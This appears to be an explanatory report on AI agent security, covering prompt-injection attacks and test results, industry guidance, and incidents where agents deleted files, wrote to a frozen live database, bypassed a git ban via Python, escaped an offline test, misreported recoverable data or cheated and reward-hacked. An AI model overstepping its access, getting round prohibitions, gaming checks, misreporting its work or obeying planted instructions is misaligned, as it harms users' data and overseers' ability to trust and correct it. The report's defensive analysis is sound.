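In practice, defences often fail together. A message that reads like ordinary office correspondence may fool the model, the filter and the user for the same reason, and this is more likely when the filter is itself a language model. A weak layer can also add little protection. In Anthropic's tests from November 2025, a simulated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 7.6% of the time when the Chrome extension's original safeguards were added. Improved safeguards cut the rate to 1.4%.

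A layer of defense can also check at the wrong time. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, a planted document may leave a false note there. Anthropic points out that by the time the agent acts on the note, the filter has long since cleared the document, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. In November 2025 it wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk". In its current guidance for the Chrome extension, it reports a rate below 0.08% in internal tests but still warns, "The risk is not zero." A newer model, Opus 5, resisted the attacks in all 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

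Even a very low rate produces victims when many people use a product. If ten million users each faced one attack as strong as those in Anthropic's tests, a success rate of 0.08% would mean 8,000 hijacked agents. Banks can tolerate similar odds of card fraud, and victims can bear it, largely because banks spread the cost and usually refund the customer. Anthropic does not promise this in its guidance, and it tells users of the extension that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages.

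Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive data. Users who follow this advice greatly reduce their risk but give up many of the tasks for which an agent with wide access would be most useful.

### The industry's joint guidance

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in June 2026, is the nearest thing to a common position among developers. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It calls agents a "qualitative shift" and notes that existing security frameworks predate them, and it does not describe the risks as familiar.

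The Forum's recommendations are nevertheless close to what the engineers want. The Forum accepts that the model and the harness that runs it can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Conventional controls with fixed rules are better suited to the environment where the agent runs and the tools it can use, and these controls determine how much damage a failure does. A planted instruction that could be used to steal data through an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords may achieve little against an agent in a tight sandbox. Because research on prompt injection is still maturing, the Forum advises against relying on detection alone and wants some limits that hold regardless of what text the agent reads.

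The Forum's most specific advice concerns what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker generally needs all three to steal data through an agent. For higher-risk uses, the Forum discusses limiting an agent to two at once, a rule for which it cites Meta. For example, an email agent could read only messages from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients.

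In the concert errand, the agent has all three properties because it reads a private calendar, browses pages written by strangers and sends messages to friends. To comply, it would have to hand part of the job back to the user or do that part under tighter limits, perhaps by messaging only the two friends.

The Forum acknowledges such drawbacks. Permissions that expire after each task get in the way of recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Confirmation requests that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". The Forum also lists unsolved problems, including how to monitor agents without invading users' privacy and how to measure agents' reliability when no one is attacking. It divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool makers, outside services and users, and notes that the possible damage grows with the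 permissions a user grants. But users can choose only among the permissions a product offers, and the brief sets no minimum that members must meet.

### What would count against each view

Engineers and developers recommend many of the same measures, but they trust the model to different degrees. An engineer who follows Willison's advice assumes that an attack will eventually succeed and asks what the attacker could then reach. Developers expect the model to refuse nearly every attack, so they are willing to give it more access. With automatic approval, Anthropic even relies on Claude to judge Claude's own actions.

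The engineers' view would be weaker if agents often did serious harm without exceeding tight permissions. Anthropic gives two examples in its response to NIST. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the human resources system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. An engineer can reply that the offer letters should never have been in shared storage, and that permission to edit invitations amounts to permission to send messages. Both replies are correct, but these problems are much easier to see afterwards. If engineers cannot tell in advance which harmless-looking permissions are dangerous in combination, least privilege will protect people less than its supporters hope. It would also protect them less if tight limits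 annoyed users so much that they granted agents every permission.

The developers' view would be in doubt if the same planted message regularly got past several layers of defense, or if losses rose sharply once criminals found agents worth attacking. Companies' own test results cannot rule out either outcome, because the tests combine techniques already known to work, and Anthropic warns that new attacks may fall outside them. Losses that stayed low while agents became common and attackers tried hard would be much better evidence for the developers' view.

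Neither view fully answers Signal's complaint about the company that runs the agent. Least privilege does reduce the data the company receives. The developers' layers of defense mainly protect against outsiders, and some of them, such as the automatic check that can keep screenshots, leave the company with more data.

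## Whether agents can be stopped from obeying hidden instructions

Tiwari and the developers disagree about how reliably a language model can ignore planted instructions. That reliability depends partly on what the model receives when an agent reads an email.

### One stream of text

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to answer the emails that arrived overnight. One of them is from an attacker and is worded to make the agent look for bank statements in the mailbox and send them to the attacker.

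The harness gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model estimates the probability of each possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), and repeats this calculation as it writes. The output might be a reply to a colleague or a command to search the mailbox for "statement". The attacker's words are also in the sequence, so they can make that search more likely, just as the user's words can.

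Developers label the text an agent reads, for example by marking where the user's request ends and an email begins. OpenAI also trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, using what it calls an instruction hierarchy. But the models learn this distinction from examples, and nothing in their computation forces them to give the email less weight than the request.

A blanket rule against acting on emails wouldn't work either, because the user wants the agent to deal with them. If the user's accountant emails to ask for the March statement, sending it may be right, but an attacker could send the same request. The agent often has to guess who is asking and whether the user would agree. OpenAI therefore advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they give planted text more room to mislead the model.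 It adds that narrower requests make attacks harder but do not rule them out.

Hidden instructions can also reach an agent through channels other than email. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browsing agent encounters as a possible carrier.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. Many websites built their database commands, written in the language SQL, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who typed SQL into a box meant for a name could get the database to run it, and perhaps copy or change every record.

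SQL injection has a structural fix, the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database interprets the command without the text, then uses the text only as a value to look up. If a visitor types "delete all customers", the database searches for a customer with that name.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, not to expect to separate instructions from data in language models as they can in databases. A database handles the two differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only ever predicts the next token, so there is no such difference for engineers to enforce. In his view, training models to prefer instructions,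 or marking which text is data, overlays the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

An agent cannot answer an email unless the email's contents influence what it writes, whereas a database can look up a name without interpreting it. Even labeling the email perfectly as data would not settle how much influence to allow. Some newer designs keep untrusted text from steering the agent's actions by restricting what the agent can do after reading it, but the model itself is still vulnerable.

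David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, such as Tymshare's compiler, but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool. He tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and he doubts filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He sees value in logging failed actions, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and may reveal themselves as they do.

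SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. David C fears that agents will bring a similar wave of breaches. He doesn't mention that newer language models are better at noticing attacks, an improvement databases never made. But website owners in 2010 could have adopted a complete fix, and no such fix exists for agents today.

### What tests measured in 2026

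An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on the test. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card (a report on safety testing) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the attacks or the attacking software for every test except the browser one. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also added a second check that can block the agent's actions.

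| Test of Fable 5.1 | Size | Could the attacker adapt? | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (coding, tools, computer use) | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | No, people wrote the attacks earlier against other models | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | No figure |
| Coding, older attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Partly, it trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
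| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Partly, with longer training on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | No, the attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

The benchmark in the first row is the closest to an independent comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with several developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, using attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic left out models that attackers had targeted in the competitions, because attacks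 tailored to a model make it look worse. This is reasonable, but it also means that nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1.

Comparisons on the same version of the benchmark show clear progress. According to The Decoder, the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and Opus 5 scored 4.8% on this larger set. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the larger set, so comparing it with Opus 5's earlier 2.0% would understate the improvement. In another case, the same mistake could hide worse performance.

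The tests differ on where agents are weakest. On the benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a screen, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. Gray Swan's attacking software showed the opposite pattern. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against computer use and hundreds of times against coding.

The browser row shows no successful attacks in 1,100 attempts with the safeguards on, which is good news for users, though the number of trials is limited. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, which is about 0.27% for 1,100 attempts. But the ten attempts in each scenario have much in common, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to 3/110, or 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Without the safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in scenarios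 that Anthropic judged to be low-severity.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models seem to be improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

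Other developers have published less. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared their safety documents and found that Anthropic tested prompt injection in four settings and, for three of them, showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks in one setting, connectors, and gave a single score. Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. Few attacks worked when testers typed them into the chat, but more worked when they arrived through tools and outside content, as the bank-statement email would, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's next model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

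### When the attacker improves

The two coding rows in the table cover the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan changed only the attacker, which it trained for longer and on a wider variety of attacks, and the success rate rose from 9% to 57%. Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93% without probes and from 0.39% to 18.21% with them. Even with probes, it succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

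Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but not a forecast. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker does not know exactly how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every attempt. These are fair reasons not to treat 91% as the risk a programmer faces. But they do not make the 2.68% more reassuring, because the older attacker had the same advantages, and a low rate in one of these tests may simply mean that the attacker was not very good.

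A perfect score can be just as misleading. In February 2026, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported. By September, the stronger attacker succeeded in most or all of the coding scenarios against every newer Claude model in the test. The models and test conditions had changed, so this does not show that Claude got worse, but a company that relied on the February result would have had a false sense of security.

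Nasr and colleagues showed in *The attacker moves second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to a published defence can usually get past it. The commonly used robustness tests have a related problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models scored so well on these tests that the tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI responded in July with an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, which it trained to find weaknesses that the old tests missed.

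Anthropic's results also show one safeguard undermining another. When a filter detects a request that might involve a cyberattack, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This result probably overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filter may have diverted the requests most likely to contain a strong attack. But users get the whole product, including the filter, so the higher success rate across all requests is the relevant one for them.

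### A 1% rate over 100 attempts

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Measured results differ from this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's November 2025 figures for that model. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 when it operates a screen.

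| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1%. The formula predicts too many successes because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks always succeed in one situation out of 100 and never in the other 99. The average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a situation at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Fable 5.1's coding results with the older attacker show a milder version of this pattern. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all, but nine were never broken.

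Attempts can also depart from independence in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and the first 99 don't have to reach the victim. The attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on their own mailbox and send only the version that worked. The victim's settings and emails may still make the attack fail, as Anthropic's point about unknown deployments implies, but millions of people use the same few products with mostly default settings.

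This also affects how harm would spread. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each agent has a 1% chance of obeying and the outcomes are independent, almost any email would fool about ten of the thousand agents. If the agents run the same model, they are more likely to fail together, so most emails would fool hardly any of them and an occasional one would fool a great many. The average could be the same in both cases, but for a company, handling ten hijacked accounts every day is a very different problem from seeing none for months and then thousands in one morning.

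### Demonstrations and losses

Most of the evidence from real products comes from demonstrations in which researchers attack their own accounts. The best-known involves EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an outsider's email to an employee could later make Copilot leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

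Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes a wider range of flaws in AI browsers, which have an agent built in. The security firm's researchers attacked several of these products. In one attack, the user asked for a summary of the page, and a direct message on Instagram led the agent to pass on the names of the user's contacts. In another, a web page got the agent to log the user in to an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might then type something private. The researchers could also make an agent fetch data from a different site where the user was logged in and leak it.

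Ordinary browsers block much of this with the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data from another. An agent that can open any site with the user's saved logins gets around it. Trail of Bits found that the models' training was "not a real obstacle in practice", which seems to conflict with the low rates of successful attacks in Anthropic's browser test. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure with it. Those browsers may have used weaker models or lacked the safeguards that Anthropic tested.

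The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, demonstrated that when an agent checks outside code for security problems, instructions planted in the material it is checking can hijack it. Using an agent to check untrusted code may therefore put users at risk from that code.

Publicly confirmed losses from planted instructions are much rarer. That fits what OpenAI and Anthropic said about attackers' habits, but victims may also not realise what happened. In the bank-statement example, the mail service would record an ordinary message from the user's own account. The user might never connect a later fraud to an email the agent answered months earlier.

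### Which view the falling rates favour

In August 2025 the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025). This is still true if "secure" means a guarantee, because the 2026 models process an email in the same way as their predecessors. They are just much less likely to obey instructions hidden in it. The developers never promised a guarantee, though, and they have reduced the risk more than many critics expected. When browsing ordinary websites, an agent with current safeguards now resists the kinds of attack that most people are likely to encounter.

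There can be as many victims as before even when a smaller share of attacks succeed. If the success rate falls to a tenth but ten times as many attacks reach agents, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. The total harm then grows if users give their agents access to bank accounts as well as calendars. Both changes become more likely as models improve, because people give more tasks and access to an agent they trust.

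Which view the results support also depends on the user. Criminals who send the same email to everyone have little chance of fooling a well-protected agent, and someone who uses the agent only to sort newsletters loses little if it is fooled. A journalist or an executive may face attackers who are willing to rehearse for months. For them, the results with the stronger attacker are a better guide than the 1% on the benchmark, and the critics are right that how much an agent can reach matters more than how often it refuses. A better model would make the user in OpenAI's example safer, but keeping the agent that answers the overnight email from opening the bank statements would help more.

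## What agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them

An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still lose its user's files or send private data to the wrong person. Such failures come in three kinds, and a safeguard that catches one kind may miss another, though a single incident can involve all three. The agent may make a mistake while trying to do what the user asked, such as deleting the wrong folder. It may overreach by using access that the task did not call for, such as a password it came across in another file. It may also report falsely, either by telling the user that it did something it did not do or by leaving out something it did.

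### Deleted files

In September 2026 a developer named Craig was using Claude Code to repair a program that analyses historical data on stock options. He told it to copy the files that needed fixing, correct and test the copies, and leave his working files alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the first ten of the job's 11 parts went smoothly. In the last, Claude had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were really pointers to Craig's working files. While clearing out the old copy, Claude followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The deletion took just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

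Claude then told Craig to stop and read its message because it had broken something. It had also damaged the project's Git repository, which programmers use to restore earlier versions of their files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the saved contents were gone.

Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed Craig for neglecting basic precautions. They were partly right, since a copy on another machine would have saved the files. But he had given the right instruction, and the agent's ten successes had given him some reason to trust it. Ten successes are limited evidence, though, because an agent that fails at one such task in five would still complete ten in a row about 11% of the time.

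William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made a more ordinary request in November when he asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. It said it had done so "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The request did not require deleting a document, but Claude's access to his files allowed it. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of stored files. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude could not reach this version history.

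### Using access the task did not call for

In the best-known case of overreach, in July 2025, an AI agent deleted records on more than a thousand executives and companies from a live database. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an app with the agent, made by Replit, a company that hosts programs as well as helping people write them. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but the agent could still write to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode that would let the agent plan without making changes.

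Replit's remedy removes the access, so it works even if the agent ignores the user's instructions. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer argue for this approach in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026). They write that agents only sometimes obey written prohibitions, and that an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again shortly afterwards. Agents can also get around lists of forbidden commands. Some that were barred from using the git command reached the same functions through a Python script.

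An agent that works around a prohibition may be trying to finish the job. When a command fails, a coding agent reads the error and tries something else until the task is complete. This saves the user much effort, but the agent can also mistake a deliberate restriction for another error to get past.

Agents can misjudge a task's limits even when people have tried to make them clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. A hacking test has little in common with sorting someone's email, so the incident doesn't show how often a personal agent would overstep.

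### Reporting work that was not done

Replit's agent also told Lemkin that the deleted records could not be restored. He tried the company's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that could still be recovered. Craig's agent did much more damage to his files but reported it immediately.

METR, which evaluates AI models, catalogues cases where agents clearly acted against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of the 44 incidents so far, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is reassuring for a company with a security team, but few people read the logs of an agent on their own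 laptop.

METR's catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people. METR included only conduct that was clearly against the user's wishes, and 18 of the cases are the most interesting from its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and a company that publishes more about its models' failures will have more entries.

One explanation for false reports is the way agents are trained. Developers reward an agent when an automatic check finds that it has completed a task, so the agent can earn the reward by fooling the check instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, describes agents that write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. If the agent then tells the user that all the tests passed, the statement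 is literally true but badly misleading. MIRI cites a finding by the researcher Thaman that the agent's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, which suggests that models often treat the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke the rules is not a dependable check either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

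### OS-BLIND

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop with programs such as a browser, an office suite and an imitation of Gmail. Every request sounds harmless. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page that asks for a password. In the other 141, the agent does the harm by carrying out the request, as when it forwards a document to an outsider without noticing the login details in it. The researchers counted only concrete harm, so an agent that opened a phishing page but typed nothing into it passed.

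| Agent | Dangerous surroundings (159 tasks) | Harm through the agent's own actions (141 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet directed by GPT-5 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B (open model) | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B (open model) | 98.7% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

When the researchers reworded the requests to state the harmful aim openly, the agents did harm much less often. The researchers also found that the models were cautious mostly in the first few steps of a task and rarely became cautious again later. This may explain why Sonnet did worse when GPT-5 directed it. GPT-5 split each task into smaller jobs, and Sonnet saw only those jobs, not the context that might have made it stop.

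These percentages can overstate the risk of a single attempt, because each agent tried every task three times and one harmful attempt was enough to count the task as a failure. Opus, at 48%, could have done harm in anywhere from 16% of attempts, if each failed task went wrong only once, to 48%, if those tasks went wrong every time.

The first group of tasks also doesn't fully fit the case where nobody is attacking, because somebody has to make a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. The second group is closer to the failures in this section, but it includes tasks that result in harassment or misinformation, which mostly hurt people other than the user. Developers have replaced the Claude models several times since the test, so the exact rates are out of date. But the rates suggest that an agent can judge the request and then stop judging the consequences, and that weakness is still plausible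 on a person's own device.

A newer benchmark, *SEAM* (2026), tests for this weakness using everyday hazards such as allergies, drug interactions and child safety. It gives the agent two facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In Green's example of the dinner for six, an agent might read about a guest's nut allergy in one app, then use another to order a dessert with nuts. Reading more of the user's messages helps only if the agent connects them with what it is about to do.

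### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

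| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ from Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

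For someone choosing an agent for a home computer, the results are useful evidence about overreach and false reporting, since an agent that takes shortcuts with shared storage may well take them with a family photo library. The results are much less informative about mistakes. Claude didn't delete Craig's files to gain anything, so a test of cheating would probably not have counted the deletion, and a clumsy but honest agent could score 0% on such a test. OS-BLIND would not have detected the mistake reliably either, because it mainly tests whether agents notice danger. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent deletes the wrong folder, which is how Craig lost his files and Baude nearly lost his.

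### Whether better agents do less harm

Newer models seem to cheat less. Claude's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models had rates below 20%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. More capable agents should also make fewer simple mistakes, such as failing to recognise that a folder is only a pointer.

However, greater capability alone does not make an agent more restrained. In OS-BLIND, the larger EvoCUA model did harm slightly more often than the smaller one, and neither ever refused a task. Ding and colleagues conclude that greater capability mainly helped such models finish harmful tasks. A weak agent sometimes gets lost before it can do any damage. The newest models' low cheating rates are therefore probably due in large part to training aimed at their conduct, and a developer that does too little of this training could release a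 very capable agent that behaves badly.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if models cheat no more often, because a better model may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. A user who has watched an agent succeed ten times is also likely to stop watching, though watching would not have helped Craig much, because his agent deleted more than 500 files a second.

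When the task and access stay the same, current evidence suggests that a better model is safer. But people trust better agents with more tasks and access, and nobody has published figures on total losses that would show which effect is larger.

### Undo, backups and staged changes

Most of the problems that users report cause no lasting damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints about agents, mostly from sites where programmers gather. A language model rated 79% of them as involving no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% (121 complaints) as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about a task that went well, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

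The easiest safeguard to provide is a way to undo what an agent does. When a person deletes a file with the mouse, the computer normally moves it to a bin until someone empties it. The terminal commands that programmers' agents rely on usually bypass the bin. Chen and colleagues note that two sets of actions can look equally capable and still differ greatly in how easily a user can reverse them. A developer could give an agent a delete tool that only moves files to the bin. This has few drawbacks besides using disk space, but an agent that can also run any command could still delete files permanently.

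A backup helps only if the agent cannot destroy it along with the original. Craig's Git history was on the same machine as his files, and Claude deleted both. Baude got the files back because Dropbox kept old versions on its own servers. Syncing a folder to the cloud would not have been enough by itself, since syncing copies deletions too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and the show could not air. Even a good backup lacks whatever the user did since the last copy, and the user has to notice the damage before the service discards the old versions. If an agent conceals a deletion, the user may not notice until those versions are gone.

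Staging prevents damage by having the agent work on a copy, which replaces the original only after the user has looked at a list of the changes. Craig had asked for this arrangement, but his copy contained pointers back to the originals. A fully separate copy would have protected him, as would a sandbox that kept the agent away from the working files. Staging requires the user's attention, and Vyskočil and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 33,000 sets of code changes by agents, which found that proper review takes more and more effort.

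These safeguards all depend on the user controlling every copy that matters, which is no longer true once a message leaves the device. The "undo send" button in an email program only delays the message for a few seconds. After that, the recipient has a copy, and restoring the sender's mailbox from a backup doesn't affect it. Some chat apps let people delete a message from everyone's phone, but a friend may already have read it or taken a screenshot. After a leak, a user can change a password and ask the bank for a new card, but can't replace a medical history.

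Any check on outgoing messages and data therefore has to happen before the agent sends them. The agent could save its messages as drafts for the user to send, or hold them in an outbox for an hour so the user can cancel them. An hour's delay hardly matters when the agent is telling two friends about a concert, but it would make the agent useless for agreeing with them on which day to go.

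## Whether consent protects users, and where their data goes

Companies that offer agents often defend wide access by pointing out that the user agreed to it. If people understand what they are agreeing to, those who want an agent to read their messages can have one and everyone else can refuse. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, has been the most public test of this defence.

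According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each user's agent runs on a private virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. Users link other apps to it through connectors. A Mac version, released ten days after the launch, can work with the files, messages, calendar, notes and mail on the user's computer.

### Jason Aten's messages

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Meta's Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. Muse also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered choosing not to, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*.

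*Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Verge article in which a user asked Muse how it knew something. Muse replied that it had seen notification previews, not his message history, but it had no good answer when he asked how it was getting the previews.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, answered that Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. His colleague David Singleton gave Aten a more technical account, reported in Сизов's *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (2026). Singleton said the user must first grant Full Disk Access and then choose how much of Messages Muse may read, an option that Muse greys out until access is granted. He also said that even a bug in Muse could not get around these protections. According to IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信*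 (2026), Muse also restarts after the permission change, which makes an accidental approval less likely.

Mac developers tested whether Meta could be right. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own app, which, like Muse, runs outside the Mac's sandbox. macOS blocked the app from opening the Messages database without Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by having the app control Terminal, but macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

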